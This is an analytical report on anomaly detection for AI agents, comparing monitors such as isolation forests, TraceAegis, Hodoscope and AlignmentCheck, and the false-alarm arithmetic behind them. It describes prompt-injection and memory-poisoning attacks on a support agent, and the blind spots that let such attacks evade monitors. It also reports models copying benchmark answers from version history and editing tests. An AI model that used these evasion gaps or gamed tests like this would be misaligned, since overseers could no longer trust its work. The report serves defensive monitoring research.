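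The Mahalanobis distance, which Min and colleagues' activation detector also uses, takes the correlation into account. For two measurements with z-scores $z_1$ and $z_2$ and correlation $\rho$, its square is

$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1 - \rho^2}$$

The busy hour gives $D^2 = 4.2$ and the strange one gives 80. If the data are normally distributed, a limit of 9.2 flags 1% of harmless hours. Only the strange hour exceeds this limit and triggers an alarm.

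*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) combines the Mahalanobis distance with limits that adjust to recent activity. The system turns about 15 measurements into five scores, for qualities such as efficiency, safety and cost, and tests them separately and together. In simulations of agents that drifted from their goals, it raised an alarm after an average of 5.6 seconds, with a false positive rate of 0.9%. Fixed limits took 12.3 seconds, with a rate of 4.5%, and the Mahalanobis distance alone took 10.1 seconds, with a rate of 3.1%. An improvement is plausible, but its size is uncertain. The table implies that the system detected goal drift 6.7 seconds sooner than fixed limits, while the paper's text gives 2.3 to 3.9 seconds across all types of anomaly.

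The Mahalanobis distance assumes that normal activity forms a single cluster around the average. Suppose half of the support agent's tickets are password resets, which take about two calls, and half are fraud disputes, which take about 14. The average is eight, so a session with eight calls scores zero, although no normal session looks like it.

Density methods handle this better. They count how many past sessions are close to the new one, or measure how far away the nearest ones are. The session with eight calls is six calls from either group, so it stands out. The team has to put the measurements on a common scale first, or a count that runs into the hundreds will outweigh an error rate between 0 and 1. Too many irrelevant measurements also make all sessions look about equally far apart. A legitimate task that comes up twice a year has few neighbours, so the detector will probably flag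 it every time.

### Isolation forests

In *Isolation Forest*, Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008) proposed separating unusual cases instead of describing the normal ones. The algorithm takes a random sample of sessions and picks one measurement at random, such as the number of records read. It then splits the sessions at a random value between the lowest and highest in the sample. It splits each resulting group the same way until every session is alone or the tree of splits reaches a height limit. Unusual sessions tend to end up alone after few splits.

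For example, suppose that in a sample of 256 support sessions, 255 read between one and six records and one read 300. If the algorithm divides the sample by number of records, the dividing value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 300. About 98% of the time it falls between 6 and 300, which separates the large session from the rest in a single division. The ordinary sessions need many more divisions to separate from one another.

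A single tree depends heavily on chance, so the method builds many and averages the number of divisions, $E[h(x)]$, that each session needs. The usual score is

$$s(x) = 2^{-E[h(x)]/c(n)}$$

where $c(n)$ is the average number of divisions expected for a sample of $n$ sessions, about 10.2 for 256. A session that needs four divisions scores 0.76 and one that needs 12 scores 0.44. The team still has to choose the score that triggers an alarm.

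The forest is fast even with a lot of data because it calculates no distances or densities and works on small samples. Liu, Ting and Zhou argue in a later article, *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection*, that small samples also help when anomalies make one another harder to detect. If a hijacked agent runs 40 nearly identical thefts, those sessions form a cluster that takes longer to break up, but a small sample may contain only one or two of them. The same researchers published a variant in 2010, partly to detect clustered anomalies, according to the encyclopedia article *Isolation forest*.

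When a team trains the forest on a clean baseline, the dividing values all fall within the range of that baseline. If no training session read more than six records, a new session that reads 300 takes the same path through every tree, and gets the same score, as an otherwise identical session that reads six. The forest therefore can't detect the simplest kind of bulk theft. Rebuilding the forest with the new sessions included fixes this, and so does adding a plain limit on the number of records.

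Like the other methods here, an isolation forest works only on the measurements it receives, but these don't have to be counts. *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption* (2026) applies one to lists of numbers that a language model produces from time-series data. A forest could run on embeddings of an agent's text in the same way, though its alerts would be harder to explain because an analyst can do little with the fact that a particular number in an embedding was unusual.

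### Three methods on the same logs

With Canale's simulation, versions of these methods can be compared on the same data. The simulated company has 200 employees, 23 services and about 415,000 logged events a day. It doesn't include AI agents, so the results are only a rough guide. The behaviour baselines flag unusual volumes and new pairings, such as a person using an unfamiliar service. The isolation forest scores each hour of activity, and the sequence model flags an event that is unlikely after the previous two.

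| Method | Attacks found | False alarms a day | Attacks found within 10 false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour baselines | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Isolation forest | 36% | 270 | 3% |
| Sequence model | 58% | 14,000 | 4% |

For the last column, Canale sorted each method's alerts by score and counted the attacks found before false alarms exceeded ten a day. All three methods do badly by that measure. The sequence model finds slightly more attacks than the baselines overall but raises 44 times as many false alarms, which fits the concern that harmless activity keeps producing new sequences. The simulation assumes complete logs, so real results could well be worse, though an agent with a narrow job may behave more regularly than a whole company.

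### Learned workflow rules

The methods so far treat a session as a set of numbers or a string of tool names. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) instead learns the agent's workflow and the circumstances in which the agent normally takes each path. It builds its rules from normal traces and needs only the order of the tool calls with their inputs and outputs, all of which a gateway can record. For example, suppose the support agent has separate tools for reading billing and delivery records.

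TraceAegis builds a tool hierarchy from the normal traces. It assigns each tool a level according to how early it appears, then adjusts the levels until they are consistent with all the traces. Searching for the ticket comes first, so it gets level 1. Some sessions read billing before delivery and others do the reverse, so both tools get level 2. Summarising gets level 3 and replying level 4.

TraceAegis then splits each trace into execution units, which are simple paths with one tool from each level. A complaint about a double charge and a late parcel might produce the trace search–billing–delivery–summarise–reply, which TraceAegis splits into search–billing–summarise–reply and search–delivery–summarise–reply. The order of the billing and delivery reads no longer matters, and the baseline needs far fewer examples than one that stores whole traces.

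A language model reads each unit and writes a rule that links the conditions to the agent's action, such as "the ticket mentions a double charge, so the agent reads the billing record". It then merges the rules for similar units. After a few hundred tickets, the rule for reading billing records might list double charges, missing refunds and wrong invoices.

TraceAegis splits a new trace in the same way. A structural check then flags the trace if it contains a unit that never occurred in the baseline, such as one in which the agent replies before it reads anything. If the trace passes, a semantic check uses a language model to test whether the circumstances match the conditions in the rule. If an agent reads billing records for a ticket about a late parcel, the trace passes the structural check because the path occurred in the baseline, but it fails the semantic check.

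Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested the system on two agents they had built. One suggests hospital departments to patients who describe their symptoms, and the other files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. Each agent has 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal traces. Half of the abnormal traces follow a path absent from the baseline, and the rest follow a familiar path for the wrong reason, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

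The table gives F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, for five language models, each tested alone and inside TraceAegis.

| Model | Clinic, alone | Clinic, TraceAegis | Purchasing, alone | Purchasing, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.843 | 0.942 | 0.846 | 0.906 |
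| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.670 | 0.897 | 0.543 | 0.922 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |

TraceAegis improved every model in both scenarios. The best scores were 0.965 for the clinic, with DeepSeek-V3, and 0.936 for purchasing, with GPT-OSS-120B. In the purchasing scenario, the system caught all 150 unfamiliar paths with every model, but only 64 to 130 of the 150 familiar ones, depending on the model. Detecting an unfamiliar path requires little judgement from the model, whereas the semantic check depends on it.

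The paper doesn't report false positive rates, but they can be estimated from its other figures. In the clinic scenario, TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 found 289 of the 300 abnormal traces with a precision of 0.967, which implies about ten false alarms. Its accuracy of 0.965 fits a test with about 300 benign traces, whereas using all 1,300 would have given about 0.987. So the test set was probably balanced, and Abbasi and colleagues also put the abnormal share at about half. The other benign traces were perhaps used to build the baseline. A balanced test set would make the false positive rate roughly 3%. By the same reasoning, the rate with Gemma 3 was about 36%, so the choice of model matters a great deal.

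Liu, Ruan and colleagues also removed parts of the system to find out what each contributes. These are the F1 scores for the clinic:

| Version | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.965 | 0.948 |
| Without the conditions | 0.908 | 0.892 |
| Without the tool hierarchy | 0.756 | 0.499 |

The hierarchy contributes more. Without it, the language model had to write rules from whole traces and mixed up separate tasks. One rule combined visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology, but its conditions left out the oncology visit. The result without conditions is harder to interpret. DeepSeek-V3 still caught 275 of the 300 abnormal traces, so it must have caught at least 125 of the 150 that followed a familiar path. A check of the path alone shouldn't be able to do that, so the version without conditions probably still let the model judge content in some way.

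TraceAegis was also tested at a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in code. The company's testers tampered with the agent's work so that, in one variant, it wrote its report before checking its findings on a running program. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 such path anomalies, or 94.3%. The paper calls this accuracy, but it is a detection rate, and there is no matching false-alarm rate for the agent's ordinary work.

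All three agents follow fairly fixed workflows, and the method may depend on this. When TraceAegis processes a trace in which an agent returns to an earlier step, it moves the steps in between up to that step's level. If the support agent once searched, read a record and searched again, searching and reading would share level 1, and the system would no longer check which comes first. Later traces can only loosen the hierarchy further, so an agent that plans freely could soon have a hierarchy with hardly any order left. If the company adds a refund tool, the baseline becomes too strict instead, because every session that uses the tool contains a new unit until the team rebuilds the baseline.

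Splitting traces also discards how many times a unit repeats. A session that reads 300 billing records becomes 300 copies of one familiar unit, all of which the structural check accepts. The semantic check is deliberately lenient. It accepts a match if at least one circumstance from each step is similar to one in the rule, and it ignores the rest. This avoids false alarms when customers mention unrelated matters, but it could let through a ticket that combines a genuine complaint with a harmful request.

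The impostor's ticket would probably pass both checks too. Real customers ask the support agent to confirm their address, so the path is familiar and the stated reason matches the rule. The trace contains no evidence that the sender is not the customer.

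## Do anomaly detectors catch threats that rules miss?

Anomaly detectors catch some threats that no rule describes, but often only by flagging a large share of normal work too. In the best example of success, researchers found a flaw in a coding benchmark by comparing how different models behaved. Results were less encouraging in a test that ran rules and anomaly detectors on the same attacked agents, where the only detector that caught every attack also flagged 58 of 60 normal runs.

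### What would count as evidence

To show that an anomaly detector catches novel threats, researchers need to test it on types of attack that neither the rules nor the detector's training data cover, not just new examples of familiar types. They also have to run the rules on the same attacks, because an attack that the rules catch is no reason to add an anomaly detector. They shouldn't use these attacks to choose the detector's features or alarm threshold.

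Popular benchmarks are repetitive, which makes it hard to test whether anomaly detectors catch threats that rules miss. Abbasi and colleagues found that five fixed strings appear in 99.6% of the hijacked AgentDojo sessions they studied and in none of the benign ones. A rule that looks for those strings has an AUROC of 0.998. A detector that does well on AgentDojo may therefore have caught nothing that a short pattern list would miss.

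Training a detector only on normal sessions removes the need for recorded attacks, but other problems remain. *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach. It turns each session into a graph of its steps and the links between them, and trains a neural network to sort normal sessions into several typical kinds. A new session's score is its distance from the nearest kind, and the alarm threshold depends only on the scores of normal sessions. Zhang and colleagues report high detection rates with a false positive rate below 1%, and argue that the method extends to attacks nobody has seen before.

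One reason for caution about that last claim is that the network does learn from bad examples. Zhang and colleagues make these by altering normal sessions to break certain regularities, such as agents keeping to their assigned roles or later steps using information from the expected source. They chose regularities that known kinds of attack tend to break, so an attack that breaks none of them might be harder to detect than the ones in the test.

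Second, Skynet's normal training sessions come from one collection of agent traces, while the attacks and failures come from three other benchmarks. If a benchmark has different tools and tasks, its sessions may look unusual even when nothing is wrong. Abbasi and colleagues, who audited eleven evaluations, list this mixing of sources as a limitation of Skynet's tests. A stricter test would take the normal and the attacked sessions from the same agent doing the same work.

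### New flaws and new behaviour

An attack can exploit a new flaw or behave in a new way, and anomaly detection is suited only to catching new behaviour. A *zero-day attack* exploits a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. In *Zero Day Attacks*, Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026) reviewed 937 records of zero-day flaws from the past 20 years and concluded that most of the attacks followed familiar patterns once the flaw had let the attacker in. Many papers on intrusion detection assume instead that a zero-day attack will also behave in a new way.

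The main example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library. An attacker could send a program text that, when logged, made the library fetch code from another computer and run it. Running code on somebody else's server is one of the oldest aims in computer crime, but doing it through a logging library was new.

An attacker may also use a well-known weakness to do something that no one has described. For example, an attacker could use prompt injection to make the support agent close every complaint about one product. The company probably has no rule about closing complaints. This attack isn't strictly a zero-day, but a baseline that includes the number of tickets the agent closes could catch it.

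Jibunoh and colleagues conclude that reports of machine-learning detectors catching zero-day attacks overstate what the detectors do, and that defenders should put more effort into finding the underlying software flaws. Part of their argument is circular, because two of their three collections include only attacks on undisclosed flaws, so every attack in them had to exploit one. Their more interesting claim is that the behaviour after the exploit is familiar, but they support it with examples rather than a count, and they didn't run any detectors.

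An anomaly detector may be useful even when an attack involves familiar behaviour, because it compares a system's activity with that system's own past, not with known attacks. For example, analysts are familiar with attacks in which a web server suddenly downloads and runs a program, but a particular server may never have done this before.

Rules can also catch a new attack if it leads to familiar behaviour. Suppose an unknown flaw in the ticket software lets an outsider take over the support agent and mail 300 customer records to an outside address. No signature describes the flaw, and a signature for a particular injection phrase wouldn't help. But a rule that flags any session with more than fifty record reads followed by mail to an unknown address would still fire, because it describes what the attacker does rather than how they got in.

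### A flaw that nobody was looking for

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, came closer to a real test of discovery. Hodoscope is a tool for finding misbehaviour that people haven't yet thought to look for. It compares groups of agents, such as several models on the same benchmark, and shows a reviewer what one group does much more often than the others. It doesn't use a list of bad behaviour or learn a fixed baseline.

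The tool splits every trace into single actions. A language model then summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason. The summary leaves out file and project names, so that reading part of a file looks the same in any project. A second model turns the summaries into embeddings, and the tool places them on a flat map where similar actions are close together.

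For each group $g$, the tool estimates how densely its actions fill each point $p$ of the map. It then subtracts the average density of the other groups:

$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat{f}_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g}\hat{f}_{g'}(p)$$

Here $\hat{f}_g$ is the density for group $g$ and $K$ is the number of groups. Suppose a company compares its support agent before and after changing the model. If 6% of the new model's actions fall in one small area of the map and 1% of the old model's do, that area shows up in red. The reviewer clicks on a few points there and reads the original tool calls.

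For reviewers who prefer a list, the tool puts actions from the reddest areas first. After each choice, it favours actions far from those already listed, so reviewers don't have to read twenty copies of the same command.

Zhong and colleagues used the tool to compare 15 models on Commit0, a benchmark that removes the code from a software project and asks an agent to write it again. MiniMax-M2.5 had a distinctive cluster of actions that looked through the project's version history. The benchmark's makers had left that history in place, and it still contained the original code, so the agent could find the answer and copy it. After Zhong and colleagues reported the flaw, the maintainers removed the history and tested the models again:

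| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests the test had only 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from solving eight tasks to three, and each of the others solved two fewer. Chance could explain some of the smaller drops, but it is less likely to explain the drop for MiniMax-M2.5, which also took almost four times as long per run once it had to write the code itself.

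Nobody had known about the flaw in Commit0, but the behaviour was familiar, as with Log4Shell. Other people had already reported agents copying answers from the version history on SWE-bench, another coding benchmark. A rule that flagged every look at the version history would have caught the copying on Commit0, if somebody had thought to apply it there.

In the other two tests, Hodoscope found problems that were already public. One was the version-history trick on SWE-bench, in runs of the model iQuest-Coder. The other was cheating on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests. Two of the three researchers had helped create ImpossibleBench, so they already knew what cheating on it looked like.

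### How much reading it saves

Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first bad one. They used simple patterns to decide which actions counted as bad, and averaged the results over ten runs, each on a random half of the data.

| Test | Share of actions that were bad | Actions read, Hodoscope's order | Actions read, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
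| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 6 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3 | 29 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4 | 91 |

The tool reduces the number of actions a reader must check by a factor of 6 to 23. The figures for random selection are about what we would expect, since a reader who picks actions at random must check roughly $1/p$ actions to find a bad one when bad actions make up a share $p$ of the total. The reduction is largest where bad actions are rarest. On Commit0 it is only five actions, which hardly matters.

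These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises a bad action on sight, which isn't guaranteed. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of the SWE-bench history searches and asked whether it was suspicious, the model called it "a routine investigation step". It changed its answer after they described the trick. This is a single example, but a tired analyst could easily make the same mistake. A person has to judge every Hodoscope finding, and many of the differences between groups will be harmless matters of style.

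Removing the comparison between groups moved the first bad action on ImpossibleBench from position 4 to position 62 on average. The researchers also tried using HDBSCAN, a standard clustering method, to rank the actions that fitted least well with those of the other groups. This is closer to ordinary anomaly detection, and it did worse on all three tests. On SWE-bench, it took 87 actions to reach the first bad one, three times as many as reading at random, even though the researchers had used the answers to choose the best setting. The method ranked one-off oddities as highly as repeated patterns, and agents produce many oddities that are harmless.

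This makes Hodoscope better at finding repeated behaviour than single incidents. If a new model starts skipping the identity check in one support session out of twenty, the skipped checks will form a cluster, but a single session hijacked by a planted ticket may not. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that the tool needs a sensible comparison group and loses much of its advantage when all the groups misbehave equally. All three of their cases involve models cheating on tests, and none involves an outside attacker.

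### Attacks on an agent's own memory

In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) ran several kinds of detector on the same attacked agents. They studied agents that run on a user's own computer and keep files of memories, instructions and settings that shape their later behaviour. A hijacked agent can corrupt these files with the same permissions it uses for ordinary updates. For example, an attacker might get the support agent to note that a certain customer has already passed the identity check.

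The researchers recorded 176 clean runs to train the detectors and another 60 to measure false alarms. The runs covered coding, research questions, system administration and general office tasks. They also recorded 55 attacks. In 35 of these, malicious text led the agent to write something harmful into its own files. In the other 20, the researchers acted as an already hijacked agent and made the changes directly, such as deleting a file or blocking access to it.

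They tested two detectors that need no training. AIDE compares the files before and after a run and reports any change. Falco applies fixed rules to events in the operating system, and the researchers wrote its rules for this test. The anomaly detectors learned from clean runs only:

- STIDE, a descendant of the 1996 system-call method, raises an alarm if a run contains any sequence of six system calls that is missing from its baseline.
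- UNICORN builds a graph of which programs touched which files and compares it with graphs of normal runs.
- Two statistical baselines score the size and timing of each write to the agent's files. One pools all kinds of work, and the other has a separate baseline for each kind.

Some detectors couldn't assess every attack, so the table gives their coverage as well.

| Detector | Attacks it could assess | Detection rate | False positive rate |
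|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE (any change) | 55 of 55 | 52/55 (95%) | 32/60 (53%) |
| Falco (rules) | 55 of 55 | 43/55 (78%) | 21/60 (35%) |
| STIDE (sequences) | 55 of 55 | 55/55 (100%) | 58/60 (97%) |
| UNICORN (graphs) | 41 of 55 | 35/41 (85%) | 35/47 (74%) |
| Statistical, pooled | 23 of 55 | 19/23 (83%) | 10/60 (17%) |
| Statistical, by kind of work | 23 of 55 | 20/23 (87%) | 7/60 (12%) |

STIDE caught all 12 attacks that Falco's rules missed, but its alarms carry almost no information about whether a run is an attack. It flagged 97% of all runs, and a detector that flagged that share at random would have caught about 53 of the 55 attacks. STIDE also flagged 26 of the 28 normal runs in which the agent didn't touch its own files.

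AIDE reliably reports file changes but doesn't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. It flagged all 32 normal runs in which the agent updated its files and none of the other 28.

Of the 32 normal runs that changed the agent's files, the statistical method with separate baselines wrongly flagged 7, while Falco wrongly flagged 21. So for attacks that write text into a file, deviation from normal size and timing seems to be better evidence than these rules. But the method has nothing to measure when an attacker deletes a file or changes its permissions. On its own, it would have caught 20 of the 55 attacks, or 36%.

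These percentages are rough. The 60 normal runs are three repeats of 20 tasks, and Chen and colleagues estimate that the false positive rate of the better statistical baseline could be anywhere between 0% and 27%. The comparison also isn't a clean test of how well each method detects new threats. The anomaly detectors hadn't learned from any attacks, but the people who wrote the Falco rules knew exactly which files the attacks would target. Rules written by somebody who had never heard of these attacks might have caught none. Chen and colleagues also tested three supervised classifiers. The best of them flagged only 3 of the 60 normal runs, but it had trained on labelled attacks of the same kinds, so its result is weak evidence of how it would perform on new ones.

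### Why two identical writes get the same score

Better training can't solve all of this. Suppose the support agent keeps a file of notes about customers. In one session it adds the line "Customer 4417 prefers emails to phone calls." In another, a planted ticket leads it to add "Customer 4417 has passed the identity check." Both lines are 44 characters long, and the agent writes them to the same file, with the same system call, at the same time of day.

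A detector that sees only the file, the program, the size and the time receives identical information about the two writes. Chen and colleagues state the problem formally. Let $\pi(x)$ be everything the detector receives about an action $x$, and let $s$ be the function that turns this into a score. For a malicious action $a$ and a legitimate action $\ell$,

$$\pi(a) = \pi(\ell) \;\Rightarrow\; s(\pi(a)) = s(\pi(\ell))$$

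Whatever threshold the team chooses, the detector will flag both writes or neither. So will a rule that uses only the same information. Chen and colleagues don't claim that every attack has a matching legitimate action, and they didn't measure how many do. The argument also depends on the detector's input, and a detector that reads the text of the two notes could tell them apart.

More information helps only if it differs between attacks and clean runs. The researchers compared 21 successful attacks with 21 clean runs of the same tasks. In both groups, the system logs always identified the file that changed and showed that the agent had changed it. When the agent had read the malicious text from a file, the logs usually linked that file to the later write, but they linked harmless files to harmless writes just as often. Such records are very useful for investigating an incident, but they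 don't show which write was the attack.

A detector may do better by checking the agent's actions against the user's request. Meta's monitor AlignmentCheck gives a language model the original request and the steps the agent has taken, and the model judges whether the newest step serves a purpose the user never asked for. The monitor uses no baseline or list of attack phrases, and it never reads the tool responses where injected text arrives. Abbasi and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo, where their own detectors had failed after training on another benchmark. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, it flagged 90.0% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of benign ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 88.3% and 3.8%.

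This suggests that a detector can handle unfamiliar attacks without learning what is statistically normal. The result may overstate how well AlignmentCheck works, since Meta had already evaluated the detector's instructions on AgentDojo. On the other benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 31.3% of the sessions that weren't hijacked. The method would also miss the impostor, because the agent is doing what its user asked.

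### Finding agents that nobody approved

The same limit appears in a different task, finding AI agents that employees run without permission. *Detecting Shadow AI* also tried two behaviour rules and a combined detector in the test where matching known product names found none of 12 home-made agents. The test measures whether an agent is present, not whether it is doing harm, since most people who run unapproved agents are trying to get their work done.

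The 12 agents kept a connection open to an AI service and ran harmless commands. Three of the nine harmless workloads were "behavioural twins", which ran the same scripts as the agents but connected to an ordinary service, such as a public index of software packages. The other six were mostly everyday programming jobs.

The first behaviour rule flags a script that has a secure internet connection and runs a command shell. The second applies the same test to any program. The combined detector looks for a connection to an AI service in its catalogue, then checks whether the program also runs commands. It also uses settings, installed software and usage history as evidence.

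| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Name matching | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour rule, scripts only | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour rule, any program | 10 | 4 |
| Combined detector | 12 | 0 |

The behaviour rules found most of the agents that name matching missed, which is the benefit people hope to get from anomaly detection. They also flagged all three twins, as they had to, and an ordinary daily software installation. But people wrote these rules by hand, and a learned baseline for each computer might have treated the installation as normal.

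The combined detector's perfect score has several caveats. The researchers corrected two of its rules after it failed on five of these 21 cases, so those five no longer test it fairly. It found two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs. The scans also ran within seconds of each agent starting, whereas the detector normally scans once an hour. In a separate test with scans at random moments, 15 of 40 scans detected an agent that connected only occasionally.

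One extra agent reached its AI service through an intermediate server that wasn't in the catalogue. Both behaviour rules flagged the agent, but the combined detector missed it. The combined detector avoids false alarms by checking whether it recognises the service at the other end, so it can miss an agent when that service is new. The behaviour rules ignore identity, which is why they caught this agent and also why they flagged the twins.

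### Threats that cause no deviation

Anomaly detectors cannot find some threats until they become active. A model with a dormant backdoor behaves normally until it receives the trigger. If the company builds its baseline before then, it will record a compromised agent's behaviour as normal. When the trigger arrives, a detector may notice the change, as the activation detector described earlier often did.

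Corrupted memory has a similar quiet period between the session when the agent writes the false note about customer 4417 and the session when it acts on that note. The later session may not look unusual either, because an agent that believes the customer has passed the identity check will follow its normal procedure for verified customers.

Jibunoh and colleagues point out that the software flaw Log4Shell existed for more than eight years before anyone disclosed it, and that no machine-learning detector is known to have found it in that time. This is a slightly unfair test of detectors, since a flaw that nobody exploits produces no unusual activity, but it does support their case for searching for flaws directly. They cite Anthropic's Mythos model, which found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. For an agent, the equivalent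 would be to inspect its model, tools and stored instructions before it starts work, and to recheck the stored instructions from time to time.

Other threats are active but look ordinary, such as the impostor's request for a home address or a theft that was already under way when the team built its baseline. Attackers can also imitate normal activity. Comparing groups doesn't solve this. If all 15 models on Commit0 had copied from the version history equally often, no model would have stood out, and Hodoscope's map would have shown no red area around the copying.

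## How many of the alarms are false?

When attacks are rare, nearly all the alarms are false. A detector can catch 90% of attacks and flag only 1% of harmless sessions, yet more than 99% of its alarms can still be false. This happens when harmless sessions are so much more common than attacks that 1% of them far outnumber 90% of the attacks.

### The base-rate calculation

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) analyses the problem of false alarms in computer security. The fallacy is judging an alarm without considering the *base rate*, which is the share of all activity that is malicious. The paper's introductory example is a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, somebody who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

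Precision follows from Bayes' rule. Let $I$ mean that a session is malicious and $A$ that it sets off an alarm. The share of all sessions that are malicious and set off an alarm is $P(I)\,P(A \mid I)$, the base rate times the detection rate. The share that are harmless but set off an alarm anyway is $P(\neg I)\,P(A \mid \neg I)$, where $P(A \mid \neg I)$ is the false positive rate. Precision is the share of correct alarms divided by the share of all alarms:

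$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(I)\,P(A \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A \mid I) + P(\neg I)\,P(A \mid \neg I)}$$

Suppose a company runs 18,000 agent sessions a day and one in 10,000 is malicious. Its detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. An average day has 1.8 malicious sessions, and the detector flags 1.62 of them. It also flags about 180 of the other 17,998 sessions. Precision is therefore 1.62/181.6, or about 0.9%.

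Writing the rule as odds makes it easier to see which number matters:

$$\frac{P(I \mid A)}{P(\neg I \mid A)} = \frac{P(I)}{P(\neg I)} \times \frac{P(A \mid I)}{P(A \mid \neg I)}$$

Before an alarm, the odds that a session is malicious are 1 to 9,999. An alarm multiplies those odds by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate (0.90/0.01, or 90), which raises them to about 1 to 111. Perfect detection would increase the multiplier only to 100, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would increase it to 900. For half the alarms to be correct, the multiplier must be 9,999. At a 90% detection rate, that requires a false positive rate of about 0.009%, or 1.6 false alarms a day.

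The same detector looks very different on a balanced benchmark:

| Share of sessions that are malicious | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

In Axelsson's own scenario, a small group of Unix computers each day wrote a million log records and suffered two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. In the published results Axelsson checked, both anomaly detectors had false positive rates at least ten times too high, while the best signature-based system came close to the requirement. The anomaly results came from a single study, so they are weak evidence about anomaly detection in general.

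### Which base rate applies to agents?

Nobody has a good measurement of how often attackers hijack agents in ordinary use. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, which is surely far above the rate in most companies.

*StepShield* (2026), a study of when to intervene on rogue agents, assumes that 8.1% of runs are rogue, a rate it calls realistic. Its language-model judge detects 95.4% of rogue runs and wrongly flags 5.6% of the others, so 60% of its alarms are correct at that rate. If only one run in 10,000 were rogue, 0.17% of its alarms would be correct. The study's fixed-pattern guard flags 86% of rogue runs and 78% of the others. At the 8.1% rate, 8.9% of its alarms are correct, which is hardly better than the 8.1% expected from picking runs at random.

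The share of false alarms also depends on which harmless sessions are tested. Abbasi and colleagues' logistic regression flags 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. If attacks make up 2% of sessions, its precision is 0.117 when all the harmless sessions are ordinary and 0.039 when they are all hard negatives. A published precision therefore means little without the attack rate and a description of the harmless sessions.

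It also takes a lot of data to show that a false positive rate is low enough. If a detector raises no alarms on $n$ harmless sessions, its false positive rate could still be as high as roughly $3/n$, with 95% confidence. One of Abbasi and colleagues' text classifiers flagged none of 825 sessions that weren't hijacked, but the researchers note that its actual rate could be as high as 0.4%. At 18,000 sessions a day, that would be 72 false alarms a day. Showing that the rate is below 0.009% would take about 33,000 harmless sessions with no alarms. The company in the example produces that many sessions in two days, but somebody would have to check that they were harmless.

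### Choosing the threshold

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but causes the detector to miss more attacks. The table shows this trade-off at other thresholds for the same 18,000 sessions. It assumes that the scores of harmless and malicious sessions follow bell curves with the same spread, far enough apart to give the example detector its 90% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate. The detector's AUROC is then 0.995.

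| False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 900 | 1.8 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 90% | 180 | 1.6 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 18 | 1.3 | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 46% | 1.8 | 0.8 | 31% |
| 0.0036% | 36% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 50% |

So even a detector with an AUROC of 0.995 has to miss almost two-thirds of the attacks for half its alarms to be correct. Real detectors may well do worse, because harmless agent activity is usually skewed and produces more extreme scores than a bell curve would.

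In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the operating-system calls in 4,047 agent sessions. The median malicious session matched the median benign one on each of the most informative measurements, and the two groups differed only in about the top tenth of values. A limit on any one of these measurements that lets half the benign sessions through therefore also lets through about half the malicious ones. A detector that combines measurements can do better.

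The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector that scores individual calls for signs that an agent is leaking information. With a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless calls, the detector caught most of the leaking ones. But an episode contains many calls, and 59% of episodes had at least one flag. That rate is acceptable if each flag sends one call to a reviewer, but not if a flag stops the agent. At a stricter threshold, only about one in twenty episodes where the agent refused to leak had a flag, but the detector caught just 26% of the leaking episodes by their first leak.

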